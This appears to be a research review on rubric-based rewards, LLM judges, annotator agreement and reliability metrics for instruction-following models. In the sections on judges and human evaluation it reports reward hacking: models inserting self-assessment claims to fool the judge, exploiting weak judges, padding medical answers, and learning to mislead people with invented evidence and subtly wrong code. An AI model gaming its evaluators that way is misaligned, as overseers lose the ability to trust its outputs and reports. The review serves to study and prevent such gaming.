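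Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria, and one response meets 28 of them while another meets 15. Partial credit gives them rewards of 0.93 and 0.50, while an all-or-nothing rule gives both 0. Reinforcement learning commonly compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, so partial credit favours the first response, but the all-or-nothing rule gives the model nothing to learn from comparing the two.

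Partial credit matters most when the model is weak and the rubric is long. A model that meets each of 19 criteria 58% of the time, independently, would meet all of them about once in 30,000 attempts. Even if failures cluster, most prompts would give no training signal under an all-or-nothing rule. Surge AI reports that in a separate project on long tasks, switching to partial credit raised the share of training tasks that gave any signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

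The drawback is that partial credit gives near misses most of the reward. The response that meets 28 criteria gets 93% of the maximum, so fixing the last two faults adds only 0.07, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule it would add the whole reward.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both rules at Meta. Its benchmark has 1,645 prompts in three categories: complex single requests, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. People wrote the prompts, kept only those that a live model failed, and wrote up to 20 criteria for each. A response passes only if it meets all of them.

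Their training method is called RIFL, and it has three parts:

1. A language model trained on thousands of expert rubrics writes rubrics for new prompts, which people have written.
2. A second model, trained on human verdicts, judges whether each response meets each criterion.
3. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

The table compares this rule with partial credit on Llama 4 Maverick.

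| Task pass rate | Before training | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 60.7% | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Conversations | 51.0% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
| System prompts | 42.4% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Average | 51.4% | 58.1% | 53.6% |

The all-or-nothing rule did better on average. Partial credit did 8 points better on conversations but left the model worse than before on single requests. Because these differences are large and go in opposite directions, the averages are weak evidence for either rule. He et al. also tried an equal mix of the two and reported an average of 55.7%, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8%.

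The all-or-nothing rule was at least practical here, because the prompts averaged between six and ten criteria and the model already passed about half of them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, also uses an all-or-nothing reward for requests with two to six constraints.

Even with only two constraints, the better reward rule can depend on the starting model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained a small model on requests with two added constraints. Giving half the reward for each constraint could make the model learn the two constraints more slowly than rewarding only full success. But when the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could teach both quickly, even in cases where rewarding only full success failed. It might make sense to start with partial credit and switch to rewarding only full success once the model passes whole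 tasks fairly often.

### What training on ComplexConstraints achieved

The ComplexConstraints dataset has a public benchmark of 75 prompts and a separate training set of 1,000. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. Most of the training set is business writing and scheduling, and many constraints depend on one another. For example, a kitchen rota might have to keep anyone with a religious dietary restriction away from preparing pork. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result of 18 models on the public benchmark, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of tasks.

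Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 900 of the training prompts, with GPT-5 mini grading each criterion. They tested the model on the remaining prompts, on AdvancedIF, and on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints prompts | Share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
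| AdvancedIF | Task pass rate | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge | Task pass rate | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The trained model met 73.4% of the held-out criteria, nearly matching the 73.9% met by an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size. These are percentages of individual criteria met, not of tasks passed. If a task had 19 criteria and the model met each one independently 73.4% of the time, it would meet all 19 only about 0.3% of the time. Mehta and colleagues did not report the actual task pass rate.

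The gains on other benchmarks are more informative, because those benchmarks score whole tasks and the model had not trained on similar prompts. The largest gain was on the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model keeps following earlier instructions, where the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. In one conversation, the user asked for responses of at most three sentences and, eight turns later, requested a full camera setup for photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in all four runs, while the trained one wrote three. The model improved even though every training prompt was a single request. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many constraints is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns.

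The experiment does not show that the rubrics caused these gains. The paper compares the trained model only with untrained ones. It reports no model trained on ordinary prompts, or on the same prompts with a single overall score, so some of the improvement might have come from any similar amount of reinforcement learning. The results also come from one training run. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics are worth buying.

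AdvancedIF isn't fully independent either, since Surge AI supplied its human-written prompts and rubrics. Another team created MultiChallenge, so the 10-point gain on that benchmark is stronger evidence that the improvement extends beyond Surge AI's own data. The paper compares the 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF with RIFL's 6.7 points, but the two results came from different starting models and training methods. The paper also reports gains from rubric rewards in CoreCraft, a simulated company.

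### When easy criteria outweigh a serious failure

A reward based on the share of criteria met treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose the school cancelled the trip because a pupil was injured, and the secretary's request has 20 constraints, including a word limit and an instruction not to reveal the injury. A message that reveals the injury but meets the other 19 constraints scores 0.95, and so does a message that only runs two words over the limit. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls this problem reward ambiguity.

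The formula of Mehta and colleagues allows a solution, although their 4B run did not use it. If "does not reveal the reason" were the only penalty criterion and β were set to 1, the message that reveals the injury would earn 19/19 − 1 = 0.

In medicine, training can exploit this weakness on a large scale. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of criteria. The model's score on detailed medical rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which checked whether the response got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

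The model had learned to add reminders and extra facts, because these are easy to add, while the right decision is hard and may score no higher. Length alone does not explain the harm, because training the model to write answers 42% shorter raised the physicians' score only to 27.1.

Grouping the criteria helped more. A response earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. This raised the physicians' score to 34.9 with the wording of the criteria unchanged. Rewriting each group and adding a clause that cancels its credit for a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. Grouping is a compromise between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring, since a response can still earn something without meeting every criterion. But it recovered only about a third of the loss, so combining the criteria badly was only part of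 the problem.

### How models learn to fool the judge

A rubric's usefulness depends on how accurately the judge applies it, and a model tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. In early RIFL experiments, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. With an untrained judge, the model answered a request for a dragon-themed party invitation by writing the invitation, counting its exclamation marks and then rewriting it repeatedly.

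He and colleagues responded by training the judge on human verdicts. This raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. They also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring the response to be complete and free of such self-assessment. Viswanathan and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so they added a criterion that the response must directly address the request.

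Training exploits a weak judge much more than a strong one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly started to credit and measured the share of those verdicts that three frontier models all rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

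Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted a response that met only part of a requirement (36% of the wrong verdicts), gave credit for something the response only implied (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the right one (29%). A rubric author can test for each mistake by editing the reference response to remove half of what a two-part requirement asks for, replace a statement with a hint, or swap a claim for a similar one.

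Mehta and colleagues compared a sample of responses from before and after training and found no systematic decline in quality. A different judge graded the AdvancedIF responses, so it is also less likely that those gains came only from exploiting GPT-5 mini.

Developers can also watch for exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may mean only that one judge is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The paper proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

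### Qualities that are hard to list

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't enforce criteria the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge. Frontier models grading with the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but when they compared the responses without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

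One likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in those rubrics rewarded a response for including something, and only about 9% for avoiding a fault. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Constraints are easier to write criteria for because the user has already stated most of them. If the user says "leave out the reason", the author can add a criterion against giving the reason without having to guess that it would be a fault.

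In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, writing was the only one of four areas in which training with summed criteria improved the separate quality score, by 16 points. Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison. The paper does not establish why, but suggests that the model may work new material into a piece of writing instead of adding it at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that yes-or-no criteria may suit creative work poorly.

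Overall judgment and written criteria can also work together. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, instead of adding up separate verdicts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same change raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.7, about as much as rewriting the groups did.

Human annotators could do something similar by marking each criterion and then choosing between the responses that meet them all. The marks would show which constraints each response broke, and the choice would reflect qualities that the rubric omits. If annotators kept preferring a response that scored lower on the rubric, the rubric may be missing a criterion.

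## How well can people judge these cases?

Marks on separate criteria help only if the annotator reads carefully enough to get them right, and the fault in a near miss is easy to overlook. Suppose one message meets all 20 of the secretary's constraints and the other breaks one. Annotators spot the fault 60% of the time and pick the right message. When they miss it, they go by overall impression and prefer the faulty message seven times in ten because it is warmer. The label is then right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% of the time, and the other 28% of pairs would train the model to break the constraint. Annotators would almost never miss an obvious fault, such as an answer in the wrong language, but a capable model seldom makes that mistake.

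Long requests and responses make faults easier to miss. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked six people to compare responses to coding requests on behalf of a described user, such as a novice programmer. Two annotators agreed on the better response 94.4% of the time for plain prompts, but only 40.0% of the time when the prompts included that user's own requirements. Some annotators later said they had skimmed long responses and couldn't always tell whether a response met a technical request they didn't fully understand. The researchers call the lower figure inconclusive. It rests on only 24 paired judgments, and the annotators were judging how well responses suited the user, not whether they were correct.

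Annotators can also notice the same fault and treat it differently. In *Multi-SFT* (2026), some annotators accepted small deviations from rules such as using the letter "e" in every word, while others rejected them. Adding a middle label doesn't necessarily help. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) allows "partial" as a verdict on a constraint, but reports that borderline cases are still hard to separate from "yes" or "no".

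### Agreement beyond chance

Most preference datasets have no answer key, so collectors measure how often annotators agree. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high simply because one label is common. Suppose two annotators check 100 messages for hints at the reason for the cancellation:

| | Second annotator: no hint | Second annotator: hint |
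|---|---|---|
| First annotator: no hint | 85 | 5 |
| First annotator: hint | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 messages. But each of them answers "no hint" 90% of the time, and two people answering at random at those rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

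Here the lower figure is the more informative one, because only 5 of the 15 messages that either annotator flagged were flagged by both.

Kappa becomes uninformative when nearly every item gets the same label. In one quality check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0 because chance alone would produce the same agreement at those rates. For rare faults, it helps to report raw agreement, kappa, and how often annotators flag the same items. Fleiss' kappa can be used with more than two annotators.

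### How often people agree

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, has two labels per pair from crowd workers and two from screened experts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measure agreement between annotators using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, another public dataset.

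Hiring experts did not solve the problem. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowd workers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the dataset's six models because most of the differences cancelled out over thousands of pairs. Differences are less likely to cancel out for an edge case with only a handful of pairs.

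Long responses are hard to judge, even for specialists. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time (Fleiss' kappa 0.428), and they agreed more about law than about the arts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues had five experts rank three reports at a time by overall quality. Agreement was only 55.0%, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, which cost about $25 at the average pay of $31 an hour.

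People also disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

### When annotators agree and are wrong

Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are right, because both can miss the same error, such as a wrong reply address. Measuring accuracy requires tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of small models that are now out of date. In one part, 35 people read a model's answer to a question about a long story and its argument for that answer, then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right.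 In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Even before the models were trained with reinforcement learning, people misjudged 41% to 43% of the story answers and 31% of the programs.

The researchers then trained the models with rewards meant to imitate human judgment. The models became barely more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers more often.

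| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence on the stories, and on the programming task they wrote tangled, incorrect code that passed the tests people thought to try.

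This became a standard example of preference training gone wrong, but the training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it couldn't identify the right answer.

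Chandna and colleagues reran the set-up with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human supervisors often can't read everything either.

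The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead, but it weakens much less the finding that paid, motivated readers accept many wrong answers when time is short. The underlying risk is also real, as Chandna and colleagues accept. Later work by Mahmoud and colleagues on LLM judges supports this. Training exploited a weak judge much more than a strong one, and an annotator who lacks the time or material to check a constraint is also a weak judge.

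### Making faults easier to catch

Asking for a verdict on every constraint before the overall choice makes it harder for annotators to skim. For *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions about videos, three students trained with a codebook of definitions and borderline examples. They judged one constraint at a time, and all three gave the same verdict in 96.2% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. The comparison with 71% or 55% for overall choices isn't controlled, because the tasks differ and some of the VCIFBench constraints were as objective as a count. Hwang and colleagues also recommend separate judgments for assessing particular qualities, though they found that experts' judgments remained subjective.

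The interface can also help. *PlaylistEval* (2026) underlines the differences between two responses so that annotators notice small changes. This would suit edited pairs, in which a few words decide the label. But it could also draw attention away from a constraint that both responses break, because the shared fault would not be underlined.

Collectors can mix in items with known answers to test annotators. For constraints, they can take a correct response, break one requirement and see who notices. They should include faultless responses too, because careless annotators also mark errors that don't exist. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of the crowd workers marking errors in short hotel-style descriptions passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half.

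A few items with planted faults can't precisely measure one annotator's accuracy. Someone who catches 16 of 20 faults might have a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Dismissing the worst annotators won't remove all the inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously across annotators in a dataset of harm ratings, with no separate group of bad annotators.

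Using several annotators helps if their mistakes differ. Suppose every pair of research reports had a right answer, and each expert found it independently and equally often. Agreement of 71.4% would then mean each was right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. Real annotators tend to overlook the same details, so the gain is smaller. Still, in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% when the crowd was unanimous.

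Adjudication costs less than a full panel. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a second annotator independently checked 30% of the records of three computer-using AI agents, and a third settled any disagreement. In 89% to 99% of cases, the first two agreed on whether the agent had completed the task, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. But an adjudicator sees only the cases on which the first two annotators differ. If each independently spots 60% of faults, they differ on 48% of faults and both miss 16%, which the adjudicator never sees.

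### Estimating who is right

Given enough overlapping labels, a program can estimate each annotator's accuracy without an answer key. The method goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference pairs:

1. For each pair, the program estimates the probability that the first response is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. Annotators who seem more accurate count for more.
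2. For each annotator, it estimates how often they give each label when each of those three possibilities is true.
3. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.
4. It drops the pairs it considers ties and trains on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers the first of two messages, and two annotators who are each right 60% of the time prefer the second. The first message loses the vote two to one. If ties are impossible and both messages start out equally likely to be better, the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the first message and (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 for the second. The first message is therefore better with probability 9/(9 + 2.25) = 80%.

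The training weight comes from the entropy H of the vote, with each annotator's vote scaled by estimated reliability. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote splits evenly:

weight = ½(tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

The constant λ controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement, and the function tanh levels off at 1. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

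The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on MultiPref. Both columns give the percentage of comparisons won against a reference model.

| Training | General requests, corrected for length | Harder requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, perhaps because the program treated many more pairs as ties (29% of MultiPref, up from 12% under simple voting) and left them out. On Qwen2.5 7B, the full method gained 1.1 points on the first test and lost 1.1 on the second. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in, which makes those results harder to interpret.

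None of these tests isolates missed constraints, where the method has an obvious weakness because it infers accuracy from agreement. If four of five annotators regularly overlook wrong reply addresses, the fifth will look unreliable for noticing them. Items with known answers would give the estimates an independent check.

### Sending each item to a person or a model

LLM judges cost much less than experts, so a collector might reserve people for the items where human labels help most. In *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, Wang (2025) develops this idea in HyPER, a framework that uses a performance prediction model to route each preference label to a person or an AI. MultiPref and the 2024 paper *Hybrid Preferences* came from the same line of work.

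The benefit of human judgment depends on recognising the hard pairs. Suppose an LLM judge is right on 95% of 900 ordinary pairs and 60% of 100 hard ones, or 91.5% overall, while people are right on 95% of the ordinary pairs and 80% of the hard ones. Sending people the 100 hard pairs raises overall accuracy to 93.5%. Sending them 100 random pairs costs the same but raises it only to about 91.7%.

One easy check on a model judge is to swap the order of the two responses and see whether its choice changes. Jha tested three open-weight judges on MultiPref pairs, and their choices changed on 24% to 45% of the pairs. This check doesn't catch consistent errors, so people should also label a random sample of the items the judge seems sure about. Jha's judges agreed with crowd workers 4 to 7 points more than with experts, which suggests that high agreement with crowd labels isn't enough to justify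 leaving specialist cases to a model.

### Is disagreement error or information?

Many collectors treat a split vote as a sign of bad data. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement, and Huang and colleagues' method assumes that each pair has a hidden true label.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between annotators is not error. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers classified the causes of disagreement in a sample of these pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair.

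| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas just under 0.6. They also found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A model trained on those rewards would learn one group's preferences as if everyone shared them.

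Experts can differ on principle too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model responses with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when they don't, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, or attention to culture. An average of their ratings may match none of these approaches. A sample of three is too small to show how common such differences are, but the study shows that they can persist even when experts share a rubric.

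Single forced choices can't settle which side is right about a given pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this mathematically. Three very different groups of annotators can all produce an even split:

| The annotators | Two people disagree | One person switches when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks a side at random every time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
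| Half firmly prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same people again separates the second group from the other two, and allowing "no preference" separates the first from the third. The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are related only through their stable views, so people who remember their first answer would look more settled than they are. The researchers tested the method only on simulated data.

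Stable disagreement can come from a repeated mistake rather than a difference in values. An annotator who never counts words will consistently approve a 66-word message when the limit is 60. If the user has stated a constraint clearly, a label can be wrong however firmly the annotator holds it, and an adjudicator should correct the error. If annotators split over whether "we hope everyone feels better soon" hints at the reason for the cancellation, the constraint may need clearer wording. Both choices are legitimate when annotators split over warmth, and the collector can record the split.

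Asking annotators which constraint decided their choice would help distinguish near misses that only one annotator caught from the conflicts of value that Bao and colleagues want models to recognise. Dropping every pair that annotators disagree on would discard both.

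## How is reliability measured, and how does it differ from capability?

A model may handle the school secretary's request correctly on one attempt and wrongly tell parents to reply to the class teacher on the next, because it picks its words partly at random. One good response shows capability, which is the ability to meet the constraints. Reliability is how consistently the model meets them over repeated attempts and small changes to the request.

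Capability can be measured with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. This measure suits programming, where a developer can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. Reliability can be measured with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k for work in which every attempt matters.

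If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 80% and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%. Both equal p when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless p is 0% or 100%.

### Estimating both from repeated runs

Nobody knows p in advance, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. *τ-bench* gives these estimates for k up to n:

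pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in four of five runs. Only one of the five ways to choose four runs leaves out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4, the probability that four runs all succeed, is 1/5, or 20%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives (4/5)⁴ = 41%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. For example, if the model's true success rate is 80%, the true pass^4 is 41%. The first method gives 100% when all five runs succeed, 20% when four do and 0% otherwise, and over many repetitions of the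 test its estimates average 41%. The second method's estimates average 52%.

The formula also has a drawback, because any task with fewer than k successes scores zero. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs per task, reports the shortcut for this reason, despite its bias.

Both formulas treat the runs as interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that runs are interchangeable only if earlier ones don't affect later ones. For example, once an agent has cancelled a booking, it can't be tested on cancelling it again until someone restores the booking.

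*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests whether a new version of a model is more consistent than the old one by counting the tasks that switch between being consistently solved and not. Suppose 30 tasks become consistently solved after retraining and 10 stop being consistently solved. If retraining had made no real difference, each of the 40 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

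Many evaluations don't report enough information for any of these calculations. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers often report only pass@1, frequently from a single run, and seldom say how many runs they used.

### Two models with 90% accuracy

Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

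| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A single run of the benchmark isn't enough to distinguish model A from model B. Repeated runs are, because they separate run-to-run variation within a task from variation between easy and hard tasks, as *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes. All of model A's variation is within tasks, while all of model B's is between them.

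If attempts are independent, a model with average accuracy a has a pass^k between aᵏ, like model A, and a, like model B. Real models fall between these extremes because they tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as Vasileva found.

Model A is better if a program can verify each response, because a user can sample four responses and will almost always get a correct one. Without such a check, model B is easier to use, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

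The two models also need different preference data. If a collector samples four responses from model A to the same prompt, about a third of the time they will include both a success and a failure, which can be used as a preference pair. On the tasks that model B fails, all of its responses are wrong, so someone has to correct one or write a better one.

Capability and reliability can also respond differently to the same change in conditions. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), agents used simulated online services that failed or stalled at random. As the share of faulty calls rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 (success in at least one of three attempts) barely changed, but pass^3 (success in all three) fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resilient of the three models in the main comparison, but even its gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points.

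### How many clean runs are enough?

If a model handles the secretary's request correctly 20 times in a row, its failure rate might be zero, but it might also be 10%. A model with a 10% failure rate has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

If the failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with n clean runs. After 20 clean runs, the failure rate could be as high as about 15%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For very small n, 3/n overstates the limit. The exact limit after five clean runs is 45%, while 3/n gives 60%.

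Testers can reach 300 runs by trying 100 tasks three times each, but the result applies to the average over those tasks. A model that fails a task half the time would still pass all three runs one time in eight, so such a test could easily miss an edge case.

The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence may no longer be valid after someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. For the secretary, any broken constraint would count as a failure, and the conditions would include every way the secretary might phrase the request. Pan and colleagues also say a system succeeds when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands the question to a person. By that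 standard, a model that asks about the undefined date on the film form has succeeded.

### When the wording changes

Users seldom send exactly the same prompt twice, so repeated runs of one prompt miss an important source of failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure robustness to paraphrase as

accuracy on reworded prompts / accuracy on the original prompts

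with a maximum of 1. A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The ratio can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the score is still 1, although a user who rephrased one of those 20 requests would get a different result.

The wording and format of a prompt can distort other measurements, including question difficulty and model rankings. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions, varying the instructions and the order of the options. For every model, they estimated that at most 65% of the apparent difference in difficulty between questions would reappear under another such arrangement. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without solved examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points when two were added. Presenting the examples as earlier turns of the chat removed Llama's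 drop, so the drop was largely due to format.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, applied the all-or-nothing idea to reworded constraints. They started from IFEval, the common test of program-checked constraints, and used a language model to expand each of its 541 prompts into a set of ten related ones, which they call cousin prompts. One original asks for a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words. The new versions differ from the originals in one of three ways:

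- Rephrasing keeps the request the same but words it differently.
- Distractor addition includes another compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the grading ignores.
- Reconfiguration changes the constraint or the task, for example to "around 450 words".

A second model looked for faulty prompts. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 that contained deliberate errors.

The extended test, IFEval++, uses a measure called reliable@10, which counts a set of ten prompts as solved only if the model's responses to all ten pass. The prompts within a set vary, whereas pass^10 repeats one prompt ten times.

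GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models. It scored 95.9% on the original test and about 78% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of solving each prompt, it would solve all ten in a set only 66% of the time, so its failures were concentrated in some sets. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a relative drop of 61.8%. Rankings also differed between the two measures. Gemma 3 27B was 17th on accuracy but 7th on reliable@10.

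Sensitivity to wording explains only part of the drop. A response can also fail by chance, whatever the wording, and "around 450 words" is a harder constraint than "at least 400". Dong and colleagues' results for rephrasing alone isolate the effect of paraphrasing better than the combined score does. Even so, one user might reasonably make any of the ten requests in a set, and the secretary has the same problem whether a message broke the word limit because of phrasing or chance.

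Small changes to a number in a prompt can also affect reliability. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though the second limit is easier to meet.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* lists ambiguous requests as a possible cause of inconsistent results, alongside randomness and changes of plan between runs. If a request has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, a model that alternates between them looks unreliable even though the problem is in the prompt.

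### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that combines repeated attempts with varied prompts. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of one seed question and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Thirteen families test strict instructions that go against a model's usual output, such as a ban on something it would normally write. These families resemble the edge cases in preference data.

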